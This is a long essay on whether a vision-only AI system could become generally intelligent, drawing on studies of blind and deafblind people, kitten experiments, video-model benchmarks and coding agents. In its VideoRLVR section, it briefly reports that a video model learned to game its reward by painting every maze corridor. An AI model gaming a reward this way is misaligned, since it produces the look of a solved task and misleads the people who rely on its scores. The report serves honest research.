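Blindness is a very different loss, because language can supply much of the missing information. *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people blind from birth have mental representations of colour similar to those of sighted people. That evidence comes from Judy Kim and colleagues (2021), who asked blind and sighted adults about the colours of objects. The blind participants were less likely to know that a banana is yellow. But both groups thought that two bananas would probably be the same colour and that two cars might well not be, and they gave similar explanations. People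 who have never seen colour can therefore know a good deal about how it works.

Deafblind people have shown that it matters little to language which sense a person uses. Laura Bridgman lost her sight and hearing to scarlet fever when she was two. In the late 1830s her teacher in Boston, Samuel Gridley Howe, stuck labels with raised letters on objects such as keys and spoons. She learned which label went with which object, then how to build the words from separate letters, and eventually held conversations by spelling into people's hands. Helen Keller, who lost both senses at 19 months, began to learn language by finger-spelling when she was six and graduated from university in 1904.

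Both had a little early experience of sight and sound, so they did not start from touch alone. Still, they learned nearly everything they later knew of history or literature through their fingers. This is the re-encoding argument in practice, but someone had to do the encoding. Howe and Anne Sullivan, Keller's teacher, turned words into shapes that their pupils could feel.

Knowledge gained through one sense does not automatically transfer to another. In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke about a man born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch. He wanted to know whether the man, if he suddenly gained his sight, would know which was which just by looking. Both Molyneux and Locke thought he would not.

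In 2011, Richard Held and colleagues tested a version of this question with five children and teenagers in India. All had been blind from birth or soon after, and surgery had just given them sight. They examined a toy-like block and then had to pick the same block out of a pair. They were correct 98% of the time using only touch and 92% using only sight. When they felt the first block and then had to recognise it by sight, they were correct 58% of the time, not much better than guessing.

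The 92% score suggests that their eyesight was good enough for the task. The philosopher John Schwenkler has objected that they could have matched two views by small visual details, without seeing the blocks as solid shapes. Either way, they quickly learned to connect sight with touch, in some cases within a week. A vision-only system might learn to recognise a cube from every angle, but it could never make this connection because it would have no sense of touch.

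Half a century earlier, Held and Alan Hein (1963) had found that sight may depend on an animal's own movements. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a striped drum for a few hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness. A bar connected it to a basket on the other side, which carried the second kitten at the same speed. Both kittens saw much the same thing, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

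The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws as a surface came near, to blink at approaching objects and to avoid an apparent drop, but their passengers did not. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passengers behaved normally.

A network that trains on recorded video is in roughly the passenger's position, since nothing it does changes the next frame. That includes the game agent NitroGen, although it also had a record of the players' button presses. The experiment doesn't rule out learning from passive viewing. The passengers may have stopped paying attention, and Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens which couldn't walk about, but had interesting moving objects to watch, did learn to judge depth. A vision-only system also doesn't have to be passive, since it may be able to act.

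### Comparing natural minds with machines

None of these people or animals was in the same position as a new vision-only network. The aphasic men had learned arithmetic while they still had language. As the magazine The Psychologist pointed out, their cases could show that people can calculate without grammar, but not that people could learn mathematics without language.

The best reply is evidence from deaf children who spend years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such children can still learn mathematics, reason about how things are related and understand chains of causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. But Baldo and colleagues describe a deaf woman, whom they call Chelsea, who first encountered language at 32. She did well on several tests of visual and spatial ability but badly on Raven's Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles without words.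 This single case can't show whether her lack of language caused the low score, because a child without language also misses most ordinary teaching.

Animals and infants avoid the problem of earlier language, but they have bodies and several senses. The orangutans could feel the water in their mouths and adjust what they did as the peanut rose. Evolution had also supplied much of the structure of their brains. A foal can stand and follow its mother within hours of birth, too soon to have learned everything this requires. A network usually starts with random parameters and has to learn the equivalent from its training data. Video gives it far more hours of experience than any animal has, but it is unclear how much this makes up for the difference.

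These differences also make human failures less informative about machines. Homesigners' difficulty with large numbers reflects the limits of human attention and memory. A network with a different kind of memory may not have the same difficulty, just as a pocket calculator can handle large numbers without words for them.

AI systems might offer more direct evidence. *Language and Thought* (Rothschild, 2024) argues that only systems with extensive language training reason well across many subjects, and that they do so because language is so compact. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while 30 seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5. A system that predicts text therefore has far less irrelevant detail to deal with than one that predicts video.

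The pattern is real, and it fits the earlier comparison of Veo 3 with VARC. But developers have mostly built their general-purpose systems around language, so the lack of one without language is weak evidence that it can't be built. A representation can also be compact without using words. For example, a network can learn a representation of a street that keeps the cars and leaves out the movement of each leaf.

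Chen and colleagues tried to separate what language and vision each contribute by having models identify objects in photographs. GPT-4 with vision was right 90% of the time. Without the photographs, GPT-4 got 70% from the tags people had attached to them, after the researchers removed the answers from the tags and supplied a few solved examples. An image network without language scored about half as much as GPT-4 with vision. But that network was also much smaller and had trained on much less data, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the missing language.

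The evidence from people and animals supports two weaker claims. Aphasic adults and animals solve hard problems without words, so thought does not need words at every moment. General intelligence also does not require every sense, since Bridgman and Keller learned about a very wide range of things without sight or hearing. But no natural mind has had only vision. Homesigners can feel what they pick up, and even the kittens in the baskets could feel themselves moving.

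Ian Waterman has perhaps come closer than anyone else to relying on sight in place of bodily feeling. At 19, he lost his sense of touch, and of where his limbs were, from the neck down. He learned to walk again by watching his legs, and he could fall over in the dark. But he could still hear, talk and keep his balance, and he already knew what walking felt like.

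## Measuring what vision-based systems can do now

No person or animal has grown up with sight alone. Developers can train a network on visual data alone, but few do. VARC, which learned only from coloured grids, is an exception. The video models in the best-known tests all take written instructions, so a high score on a visual test is hard to interpret without knowing how much language the system was given.

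### Learning from pictures without captions

An early success came in 2015, when DeepMind reported a network design that learned 49 Atari games from the screen. The network received the last four frames as input and changes in the game's score as its reward. It got more than 75% of a professional games tester's score in 29 of the games. But the researchers trained a new copy of the network for each game, so each copy learned to play only one.

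The Large Vision Model, which Yutong Bai and colleagues introduced in 2023, was meant to handle a wide range of visual tasks. They collected about 1.6 billion images and video frames, turned each into 256 tokens, and trained networks of up to three billion parameters to predict the next token, as GPT-3 was trained to do with text. To set a task, a user lined up a few solved examples, such as photographs each followed by a drawing of its edges, and then added a new photograph. The model continued the sequence with an edge drawing of the new photograph.

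The system used no text in training or in use, so it fits the definition of a vision-only system, although many of its training pictures were annotations made by people. Most of its tasks were basic image processing, such as finding edges, estimating depth or filling in a missing region.

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* is a much more careful test of what captions add. It compared networks trained with and without captions on the same two billion web images. The team froze each network, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B, and trained the language model to answer questions about pictures. The networks trained with captions stopped improving at about three billion parameters, while those trained without them kept improving up to seven billion and had the higher average score from five billion upwards.

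As the team increased the number of training images from one billion to eight billion, the networks kept getting better at reading text and charts, while most other abilities levelled off by four billion. The team suspected that the networks were learning from writing inside the pictures, since web images often contain signs, labels and diagrams.

To test this, they used another model to select the images that contained any text, about half of the total, and separately those with charts, tables or documents, about 1.3%. They trained a network with two billion parameters on each set. Every network processed two billion images in total, so the one trained on the smallest set processed each image nearly eighty times.

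| Training images | Captions | Average score | Reading text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| All | No | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Only those containing text | No | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Only charts, tables and documents | No | 53.7 | 40.4 |

The network trained on charts and documents beat the one trained with captions at reading, and slightly beat it on average. It did only a little worse than the other caption-free networks on general questions about pictures, even though its training images had little variety.

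This is good evidence that a network can do without captions, but much weaker evidence that it can do without language, because the most useful training images contained the most writing. These networks are closer to PIXEL, which learned English from pictures of text, than to a system that had processed only forest footage. Language also came in through the model that sorted the images.

The tests depended on Llama-3 to understand each question and write the answer. A caption-free network on its own produces only a representation, so it can't name the animal in a photograph until someone adds a component that links representations to names. The study therefore supports the vision-first position, in which a system learns to represent the world from images and gets language later. It doesn't show whether such a network could reason about an unfamiliar problem.

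### Veo 3 and the effect of the prompt

Video models can at least answer by themselves, by producing a video. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Google's Veo models a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and generated 18,384 videos. For a qualitative assessment of 62 tasks, they generated twelve videos per task and judged for themselves how many had succeeded. The tasks ranged from outlining objects to showing how to roll a burrito, and nobody had trained Veo specifically for them.

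They measured another seven tasks more systematically. In the maze task, a red circle had to slide along the white path to a green circle, and a program checked that it did not cross a wall. On 5-by-5 mazes, Veo 3 scored 78% and Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, scored 14%.

Both figures are pass@10, the share of mazes that a model solved in at least one of ten attempts. A model with a one-in-seven chance of solving each maze on any given attempt would also score about 79%. Pass@10 is a reasonable test of whether a model can produce a solution at all, but a user who needs the solution still has to pick it out from the ten videos. A program can do this for mazes, but for many real tasks, such as planning how to get a sofa through a door, checking the answer may be most of the work.

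Results on the other tasks were uneven. Veo 3 could line up all the animals in a picture without losing or adding any, with a pass@10 of up to 93%. It scored 0.77 at detecting edges, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. Visual analogies require the model to apply the change between two pictures to a third. Veo 3 did fairly well when the change was in colour or size, but it did worse than random guessing (one in three) on reflections and rotations, which suggests a systematic error.

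The wording of the instruction also made a large difference. In one task, Veo had to complete a pattern so that its two halves mirrored each other. First-attempt success differed between the best and worst prompts by 40 percentage points when the patterns were recognisable shapes and by 64 points when they were random. The background colour mattered too. Veo 3 scored 0.74 at marking out separate objects on a green background and 0.66 on a white one, perhaps because its training videos included many green screens.

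Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better prompt might always exist. That is a fair reply to someone who points to a failure. But the dependence on prompts also makes the successes harder to credit to vision alone, because a person had to find words that worked.

The prompt rewriter is a second source of language, and it probably solved the Sudokus. The researchers' check with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that accepts images, makes it unlikely that the rewriter explains the maze, symmetry and robot navigation results. They report no such check for most of the other tasks, so the rewriter could still explain those results.

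Gemini struggled with mazes partly because they were presented as images. When it received mazes as text, it did better than Veo 3 on small ones but worse on 9-by-9 ones. Anyone comparing a video model with a language model therefore has to decide which format is fair to both.

### Rewarding a video model for correct solutions

Veo 3 had no special training on mazes, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on mazes and two other puzzles, FlowFree and Sokoban. They describe their method, VideoRLVR, in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*. They started from a five-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, an openly available video model that takes a first frame and a written instruction. In FlowFree, the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill the grid without crossing. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them.

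The training works as follows:

1. A program generates 10,000 puzzles of each kind, solves them and draws the solutions as videos.
2. The model learns to imitate these videos.
3. For each puzzle, the model then generates a group of sixteen videos of its own.
4. A program checks every video against the rules of the puzzle and gives it a score.
5. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the videos that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

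The last three stages are reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of examples. Zhu and colleagues applied the adjustments only to the first ten of the twenty denoising steps, which determine a video's overall layout. This cut training time by about 40% and hardly changed the results.

The scores in step 4 give partial credit. For a maze, the program multiplies a score for connecting the start to the goal by a score for avoiding the walls. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from what it learned by imitation. Without that penalty, the model learned to cheat by painting every corridor in the maze, which earned the maximum reward because it connects the start to the goal without touching a wall.

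The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each model solved completely.

| Model | Maze | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 before this training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Veo 3.1, without this training | 26.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| After five rounds of imitation | 66.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| After ten rounds of imitation | 69.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| After five rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning | 72.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |

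Most of the improvement on mazes came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added about six points, three more than continued imitation did. On FlowFree, reinforcement learning more than tripled the success rate, but the model still failed more than nine puzzles in ten. A maze needs one connected path, while in FlowFree each path limits where the others can go, and in Sokoban one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. Both therefore require the model to keep track of consequences over a longer sequence of moves.

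Partial credit was essential for the harder puzzles. When the researchers rewarded only complete solutions, success on FlowFree stayed at about 2.5% after a thousand training steps, because almost every video in a group failed and received the same reward. This limits the method in practice, since it needs a program that can recognise progress towards a solution. Such programs are easy to write for grid puzzles but not for most of what people do.

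Zhu and colleagues also gave the mazes to language models. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 66.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 23.0%, compared with 72.2% for their video model. They attribute this to language models having to reason about a maze as a string of tokens, while a video model works in a visual format that preserves the maze's layout.

That may be part of the reason, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. The video model had trained on 10,000 mazes from the same generator as the test mazes. The researchers also don't report whether the language models could run code, which matters a great deal because a short search program can solve any maze once it has the layout. The researchers used such a program to produce their training solutions.

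VideoRLVR reportedly showed some transfer to other puzzles, averaging 60.2 on a collection of visual tasks outside its training. The reported baseline of 26.2 comes from CogVideoX1.5, a different model of similar size, so the gap does not measure what the training added. The absolute score is still respectable, and close to the 61.0 of a larger model trained on many more kinds of puzzle.

### Scoring the process as well as the result

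Most of these puzzles are flat diagrams, unlike the footage that video models mainly learn from. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 27 tasks set in realistic scenes. For example, a toy car has to drive through a maze on a carpet, a knot has to be untied, or a beach bag has to be packed with the towel and the sunscreen but not the open glass of lemonade. Each of the 810 instances includes a first frame and a detailed written instruction.

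Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that can process images, judges both parts of the score. Completeness is 1 if the video reaches the goal, 0.5 if it gets part of the way and 0 if it fails. The rubric score measures how well the video follows the rules along the way. Each rule earns 1/(x + 1), where x is the number of times the video breaks it, and the rubric score is the average over all the rules. The final score is completeness multiplied by the rubric score.

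Suppose the toy car gets halfway through the maze, which earns 0.5 for completeness, but drives through a wall twice. If there are five rules, the one about walls earns 1/3 and the other four earn 1 each, so the rubric score is about 0.87 and the final score is about 0.43. Multiplying the two scores limits the credit for a video in which nothing moves, which breaks few rules but makes no progress, and for one in which the car reaches the goal by driving through walls instead of solving the maze.

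ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had the best overall score, at 51.0 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 at 44.4, Kling 3.0 at 44.0 and Veo 3.1 at 32.0. These scores include partial credit. When He and colleagues counted only the videos with full marks on both parts, Seedance's success rate was 14.0%, compared with 97.1% for people.

The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because they could mark their answer on the picture or describe it aloud. A model had to produce a realistic video of, say, a knot coming undone, and it could fail at that even if it had worked out what should happen. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts that spelled out the solution as fully as they could. Some models improved, but only slightly. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in carrying out a solution, although some movements are also very hard to describe in words. In one failed video, a laptop tilts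 upwards, but a cup lying on its lid doesn't roll down.

For their benchmark, He and colleagues accepted a task only if at least one current video model solved a sample of it in a pilot and at least one failed. This makes the benchmark good at separating models, but its average score doesn't measure what share of visual problems they could handle. When people compared two videos, the benchmark's judge agreed with their preference 73.2% of the time, so a difference of a point or two between models is weak evidence that one is better.

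The most useful result for judging generality is that further training helped mainly on tasks similar to the training tasks. The researchers tested a version of Wan2.2 that others had trained further on a million computer-generated puzzle videos. Its score rose from 15.3 to 55.8 on tasks with the same structure as those puzzles, but only from 29.2 to 35.4 on tasks with a different structure. On tasks that depend on the order of events, it fell from 37.0 to 25.8. This looks more like learning a set of tasks than acquiring the general ability to learn new ones that Chollet's standard of intelligence requires.

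### What happens when the words or the pictures are removed

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VBVR-Pro*, used more varied training data. They wrote programs that generate 300 kinds of visual puzzle, used 250 kinds for training and held back 50. Their test has 500 puzzles, five from each of 100 kinds, and includes all 50 of the kinds they held back. Fixed rules score each answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and always give the same answer the same score. The researchers had found that judges based on language models changed their scores for more than half of the videos when asked to mark them again.

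A larger version of Wan2.2 scored 0.182 on this test before the training and 0.670 after it. The trained model averaged 0.808 on new examples of the puzzles it had trained on and 0.532 on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. Its score on the unfamiliar kinds is well above 0.182, so some of what it learned carries over, but the drop is again considerable.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much a model depends on words. They used SenseNova-U1, which solves a problem by alternating between pictures and written notes. After the same training, it scored 0.638.

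| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.638 |
| Instruction no longer describes the task | 0.317 |
| Starting picture removed | 0.064 |
| Written notes removed along the way | 0.533 |
| Pictures removed along the way | 0.099 |

The model relied little on the notes, and even notes that contradicted the correct solution lowered its score only to 0.530. But it could not do without the pictures. This is some of the best evidence so far that a model can do much of its working in images. However, the model was trained with pictures at each stage, so their sudden absence may have disrupted it in other ways.

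The instruction mattered much more than the notes. Without a description of the task, the model kept about half its score, mostly on types of puzzle it had trained on, where the layout probably revealed the task. On unfamiliar types it scored only 0.199. For a system like this, language therefore matters more for identifying the task than for solving it.

### Coding agents on the same puzzles

A language model can also solve a visual puzzle by writing a program. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solve Vision with Code*, compared this approach with video generation on the 500 VBVR-Pro puzzles. They gave coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, the same first frame and written prompt as the video models. Each agent had half an hour and one attempt to write a program that drew the answer as a video. It had no access to the correct answers and was not allowed to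 use an image or video generator. The videos were scored by the benchmark's own rules, and an agent that delivered nothing got zero.

Codex, running OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, scored 0.923. Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 0.894, and Gemini CLI with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.893. The best video model, the large Wan2.2, scored 0.670. Luo and colleagues say it was trained with reinforcement learning, but Xu and colleagues list it among the models they trained on example solutions. Their reinforcement learning experiments used the smaller Wan2.2, which scored 0.548.

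The agents were ahead in all five categories, by very different margins.

| Category | Typical task | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Best video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Moving or rotating a shape | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.840 |
| Spatiality | Finding a route | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.816 | 0.771 |
| Abstraction | Continuing a pattern | 0.964 | 0.828 | 0.887 | 0.741 |
| Knowledge | Reading a clock | 0.872 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.699 |
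| Perception | Counting or sorting objects | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.488 |

The agents' programs beat the video models by the least on transformation, about 0.07 on average, and by the most on perception, about 0.46. The puzzles consist of flat colours and exact shapes, so a program can count the red circles by finding connected patches of red pixels. Luo and colleagues warn that this inflates the agents' advantage. Video models may do comparatively well at transformation because their training clips show so many things moving and turning.

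The agents also had more freedom, since they could run a program, inspect the result and revise it, while each video model produced a single video. Writing code did not guarantee a high score. Luo and colleagues tested 23 open-weight language models in the same way, and the best, GLM-5, scored 0.572. This was behind the best video model and just ahead of the second-best video model, which scored 0.562. Four of the 23 language models never ran a command and scored zero.

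The programs did different kinds of work. In one puzzle, three circles grow from left to right and the agent must choose the fourth from several candidates. Claude Code's program measured the circles at 21, 39 and 57 pixels wide, calculated that the next should be 75, and looked for a match. Codex found the right candidate while studying the puzzle, and its program only highlighted a fixed position. Both got the same score, but only Claude Code's program would work on another puzzle of that kind.

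To see how common this was, the researchers reran each successful program on a different example of the same puzzle. On perception tasks, 67% of the programs took their answer from the new picture. On knowledge tasks only 27% did, and more of them just drew an answer the agent had already worked out. A high score therefore doesn't always mean the agent has written a general method.

The main limit on the comparison is that in nearly every puzzle, the first frame and the prompt together determine the correct video, so a program can compute it. A video of somebody folding a shirt would be harder to compute because the cloth hides part of itself, no simple rule gives its next position, and the program would have to draw realistic fabric from scratch.

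### Why the maze and coding results are compatible

A video model beat GPT-5.5 Pro at mazes in May 2026, and later that year coding agents beat every video model on a wider set of puzzles. These results don't conflict, because the comparisons differed in more than whether the models thought in pictures or in language. In the first, the video model had trained on thousands of mazes, while the general-purpose language models may have had to answer without running code. In the second, the language models could write a search program and check its output.

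Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 23.0% of the mazes set by Zhu and colleagues. As a coding agent, it got full marks on the VBVR-Pro puzzles that ask for the shortest path across a grid. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the puzzles differ and a grid may be easier to read than a large maze. But the results fit the idea that running code accounts for much of the difference. Giving the same language model the same mazes with and without the ability to run code would test this.

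The two scores also can't be compared directly, because the 72.2% on mazes is the share of one kind of puzzle solved completely, while 0.670 is an average over a hundred kinds, with partial credit.

The maze result is evidence that a video model can learn to find a route by drawing it. However, the coding result suggests that a strong language model with a programming tool is currently more reliable on tidy computer-drawn puzzles. Neither winner was vision-only, and the coding agents had far more language than the video models they beat.

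It is unclear whether the agents would keep their lead on real footage. Luo and colleagues cite another benchmark, BVB, in which coding agents rebuild real indoor videos as animated 3D scenes. The best agent preserved only about half of the facts about what was where and when. Luo and colleagues also describe a hybrid called VideoCoCo, in which an agent writes a program that simulates the motion and a video model turns the rough result into realistic footage.

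## Finding what limits a system that only sees

A low score doesn't show why a system failed. The coding agents that rebuilt indoor videos got about half the facts wrong, but some of those facts may have been impossible to make out in the footage. Better training can't recover what the images never contained, so it helps to check the possible causes in order:

1. Was the information in the images? If a person or a hand-written program can get the answer from the same images, it was. If two situations need different answers but produce the same images, it wasn't.
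2. Did the network learn to represent it? Researchers can train a probe, a very simple classifier, to read the fact from the network's internal numbers.
3. Did the system use it in its reasoning? Researchers can alter the representation and see whether the answer changes. They can also have the system state the fact first and then solve the problem.
4. Could the system express its answer? Someone who can't draw a knot coming undone may still pick the right picture out of four, and the same may be true of a video model.

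Qwen3-VL-8B, which could read maths problems in images but skipped the working, failed at the third step.

*Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (2025) shows a failure at the second step. The task was to compare properties such as friction across videos of moving objects. An estimator based on visual cues, geometry and physics did almost perfectly on computer-generated videos and well on real ones, so the videos contained the necessary information. V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video network, also did well on the computer-generated videos, but it struggled to judge friction in real videos after training on the computer-generated ones.

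### Two tins that look the same

Indistinguishable states are different situations that produce the same image. Suppose two sealed tins that look identical stand on a table, one full of sand and the other empty. Someone tossed a coin to decide which goes on the left. A system has to pick the heavy tin from one photograph.

The photograph is the same either way, so the system's answer can't depend on where the heavy tin is. Let p be the probability that it answers "left". It is right with probability p when the heavy tin is on the left, and with probability 1 − p when it is on the right:

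**P(correct) = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½**

p cancels out, so no policy (a rule for choosing actions) can beat 50%. A larger network might have a different p, but it would be right just as often.

If the system can push the tins and watch what happens, it can do better, but it has to push them in the right way. A robot arm that slides each tin ten centimetres at a fixed speed produces the same video for both. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, make this point about their own physics test, in which a hand moves the objects whatever they weigh. A flick works better. If each tin gets the same brief impulse J, a tin of mass m starts moving at speed J/m and slides a distance of

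**d = J² / (2μgm²)**

where μ is the friction between tin and table and g is the strength of gravity. A tin that weighs twice as much slides a quarter as far. The system doesn't need to know J or μ, because it can flick both tins and compare. Whether two states are indistinguishable therefore depends on what the system is allowed to do, as well as on its camera.

*PanoTac* (2026) describes a similar test with a real robot. The robot had to lift an opaque bottle, then pour from it if it contained salt or throw it away if it didn't. Using only cameras, it made the right choice 55% of the time, close to what guessing would give if half the bottles held salt. With a touch sensor that also measured sideways forces, it was right every time. In informal trials, the camera-only robot also succeeded with a completely full bottle, possibly because the extra weight visibly bent the gripper.

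In *IMBench* (2026), another robot test, the robot must put three identical-looking cubes of 50, 100 and 200 grams in order of weight. A random order is right one time in six. According to the benchmark's description, only force sensors in the wrist can reveal the masses. That is true for a robot that just looks and lifts, but in principle a camera could also reveal them if the robot gave each cube the same flick.

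### Sound, heat, force, hidden causes and intentions

The same reasoning applies to anything a camera doesn't record, such as the ring of a telephone, unless people in view react to it. A hot stove can look like a cold one. A system that can act could drip water on the stove and watch for steam. Someone could also give the system an infrared camera, which shows heat as a picture.

Force is harder, because it often produces no motion. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) uses Newton's law, F = ma, to explain that a camera shows acceleration and the robot has to infer the force from it. A hand holding an egg gently and a hand about to crush it are both still. People have this difficulty too. When their fingertips are numb, they grip too hard or drop things, even if they can see their hands.

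How much touch matters depends on the task. *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026) tested robot hands on picking a target object out of clutter. In the easier scenes, vision alone did about as well as vision with touch and force sensing. Over all 25 trials, however, the robot succeeded 24 times with the extra sensors and 14 times with vision alone.

Images can also convey information about touch. In the GelSight sensor, which Deva Ramanan mentions in the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, a camera films a soft pad from behind as the pad presses against an object. A system with this sensor would still receive only images, but some would show contact.

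A system may have to move things to find hidden causes. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) notes that every safe viewpoint may be blocked, so that a robot has to open a container or push something aside. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a set of robot tasks, items lie inside identical closed boxes, and the robot has to find out how each one opens. In another task, the labels are on the undersides of full mugs, so reading one spills the contents, which the robot then has to put back.

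Scientists often can't intervene. David Fouhey, who works on AI for solar physics, points out in the white paper that researchers studying the Sun have only its light, often from a single angle. The Sun oscillates every five minutes, but instruments have also produced false signals with periods of 160 minutes and 24 hours. Fouhey finds that models reproduce both the real and the false signals. Telling them apart requires either knowledge of the instrument or data from a different one, and more images from the same telescope may not help.

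Other people's intentions are sometimes impossible to see. A man who takes a bicycle from a rack may own it, be borrowing it or be stealing it, and his movements can be identical in all three cases. Longer footage helps if it shows him locking up the bicycle that morning. But even years of footage may not distinguish an honest shopkeeper from a dishonest one if no customer leaves a wallet behind. People often learn someone's intentions by asking, although the answer may be a lie.

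### Why pixels are costly to learn from

A visual system's images contain much of what it hasn't yet learned, but learning it takes a lot of computation. Like Rothschild, Zhuang Liu points out in the white paper that language is far more compact than video. A visual system has to discover for itself which details matter. Liu thinks some forms of visual intelligence may need perhaps 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much effective compute and data processing as language pretraining. He gives no calculation and describes some of his points as speculative.

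In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured part of the disadvantage of learning from pixels instead of text. They trained networks to predict images one pixel at a time, much as GPT-3 predicts text. For a given amount of computation, the best balance was over 400 pixels of training data per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for language models. They attribute the difference to pixels carrying less meaning than words. The word "cat" implies fur, whiskers and meowing, while a single pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky.

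They project that a pixel-by-pixel network would need about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to reach 80% accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs. That is thousands of times more than their largest run, so the projection is uncertain. They expect such a training run to become feasible within five years if the computation used to train leading AI models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year. But they note that an older method, which trains a network by having it fill in hidden patches of a picture, gets comparable results with about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer. Much of the computation is therefore due to the training method, and the amount needed could fall a lot.

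*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) studied models that learn from text and images together. It projected that their need for visual data, relative to text, would be 14 times greater at 100 billion parameters than at one billion, and 51 times greater at a trillion. The gap was smaller in models that use only part of their network for each input. These ratios are far below Liu's, but they come from predicting pixels and drawing pictures, whereas Liu is talking about more abstract abilities.

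Some visual abilities need much less training data. Aw and colleagues trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children, without captions or labels. The network received one frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. To find an object, the researchers shifted a small patch of the picture and checked which other pixels the network moved with it. Given two images taken from slightly different positions, the network identified which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. It also came close to 100% on most kinds of simple physical prediction, such as what happens when a hand moves the lower of two stacked objects.

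A network trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. That is strong evidence that learning about objects and depth doesn't require internet-scale data. But the physics test covered only very short movements, and Aw and colleagues say their model doesn't explain how children learn named categories and activities. So Liu could still be right about harder abilities.

Ramanan suggests in the white paper that other senses would make learning easier because they give partly independent views of the same event. Suppose a system guesses whether a falling object is made of glass, once by sight and once by sound, and each guess is wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, both guesses are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When the guesses agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%. The system can use those cases as training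 labels without help from people. Two cameras would be less useful because guesses based on them are likely to be wrong in the same cases.

There is some evidence that combining modalities helps, at least for text and images. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, a model trained on both drew pictures that matched their descriptions slightly better than one trained only to draw from captions (0.622 against 0.598), and it was about as good at text as a text-only model. *More Than Seeing* (2026) found that adding images made almost no difference to learning from text, but their benefit for tasks combining the two grew with computation. Neither result shows how much touch or sound would add.

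### What a convincing video doesn't prove

Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu argue in the white paper that a model can produce a convincing video of a falling cup without representing mass, contact or friction. The video shows only that the model has learned what falling cups look like. This matters when someone wants to change the scene, for instance by filling the cup with lead.

*PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four video models that take a first frame and a text prompt. In 30 scenes, the prompt gave an object a property that its appearance didn't suggest, such as tea as thick as molasses in an ordinary teapot. People rated 47 of the 119 resulting videos as physically plausible, but 34 of those ignored the property. All four models' videos of the teapot showed plausible pouring, but none showed that the tea was thick.

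One model, whose robots often hardly moved, produced 21 of the 34 videos. Half of the plausible videos from the other models still ignored the property. The test involved language, so the models may have had some representation of thickness or weight but failed to connect the words to the scene. Only five of the scenes concerned mass.

A probe can help here, because it doesn't depend on what the model draws. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran real and simulated clips backwards through a video model's denoising steps. Some clips showed impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and the researchers trained a probe on the model's internal numbers to detect them. For the best of three text-to-video models, the probe was right about 81% of the time. A probe on the compressed clips, before the denoising network had processed them, was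 right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The denoising network had therefore learned something about which events are possible, although such models still produce videos that break the laws of physics.

But a model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it. Esmati and colleagues also added noise to one layer at a time while the model generated a video. In the best model, the probe worked best on layers in the later half, but noise in the early layers damaged the video's physics the most. The probes also recovered the starting position and speed of a thrown ball, but the researchers don't report a test for mass or friction, so the Wus' objection still stands.

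### Reasoning with pictures and with language

In the 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 70% by working from tags instead of photographs. This was an ablation study, in which the researchers removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed. The score fell to 37% when they replaced the category names with made-up words, so that GPT-4 could make less use of what it knew. It fell to 43% without solved examples, and to 45% when a simple classifier replaced GPT-4's reasoning.

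The image network scored 46%, while an untrained one scored less than 1%. The first network had some knowledge from earlier training, but only a simple classifier to choose the answer. It lacked both reasoning and language, so the study can't show which of them it needed. The models are old, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

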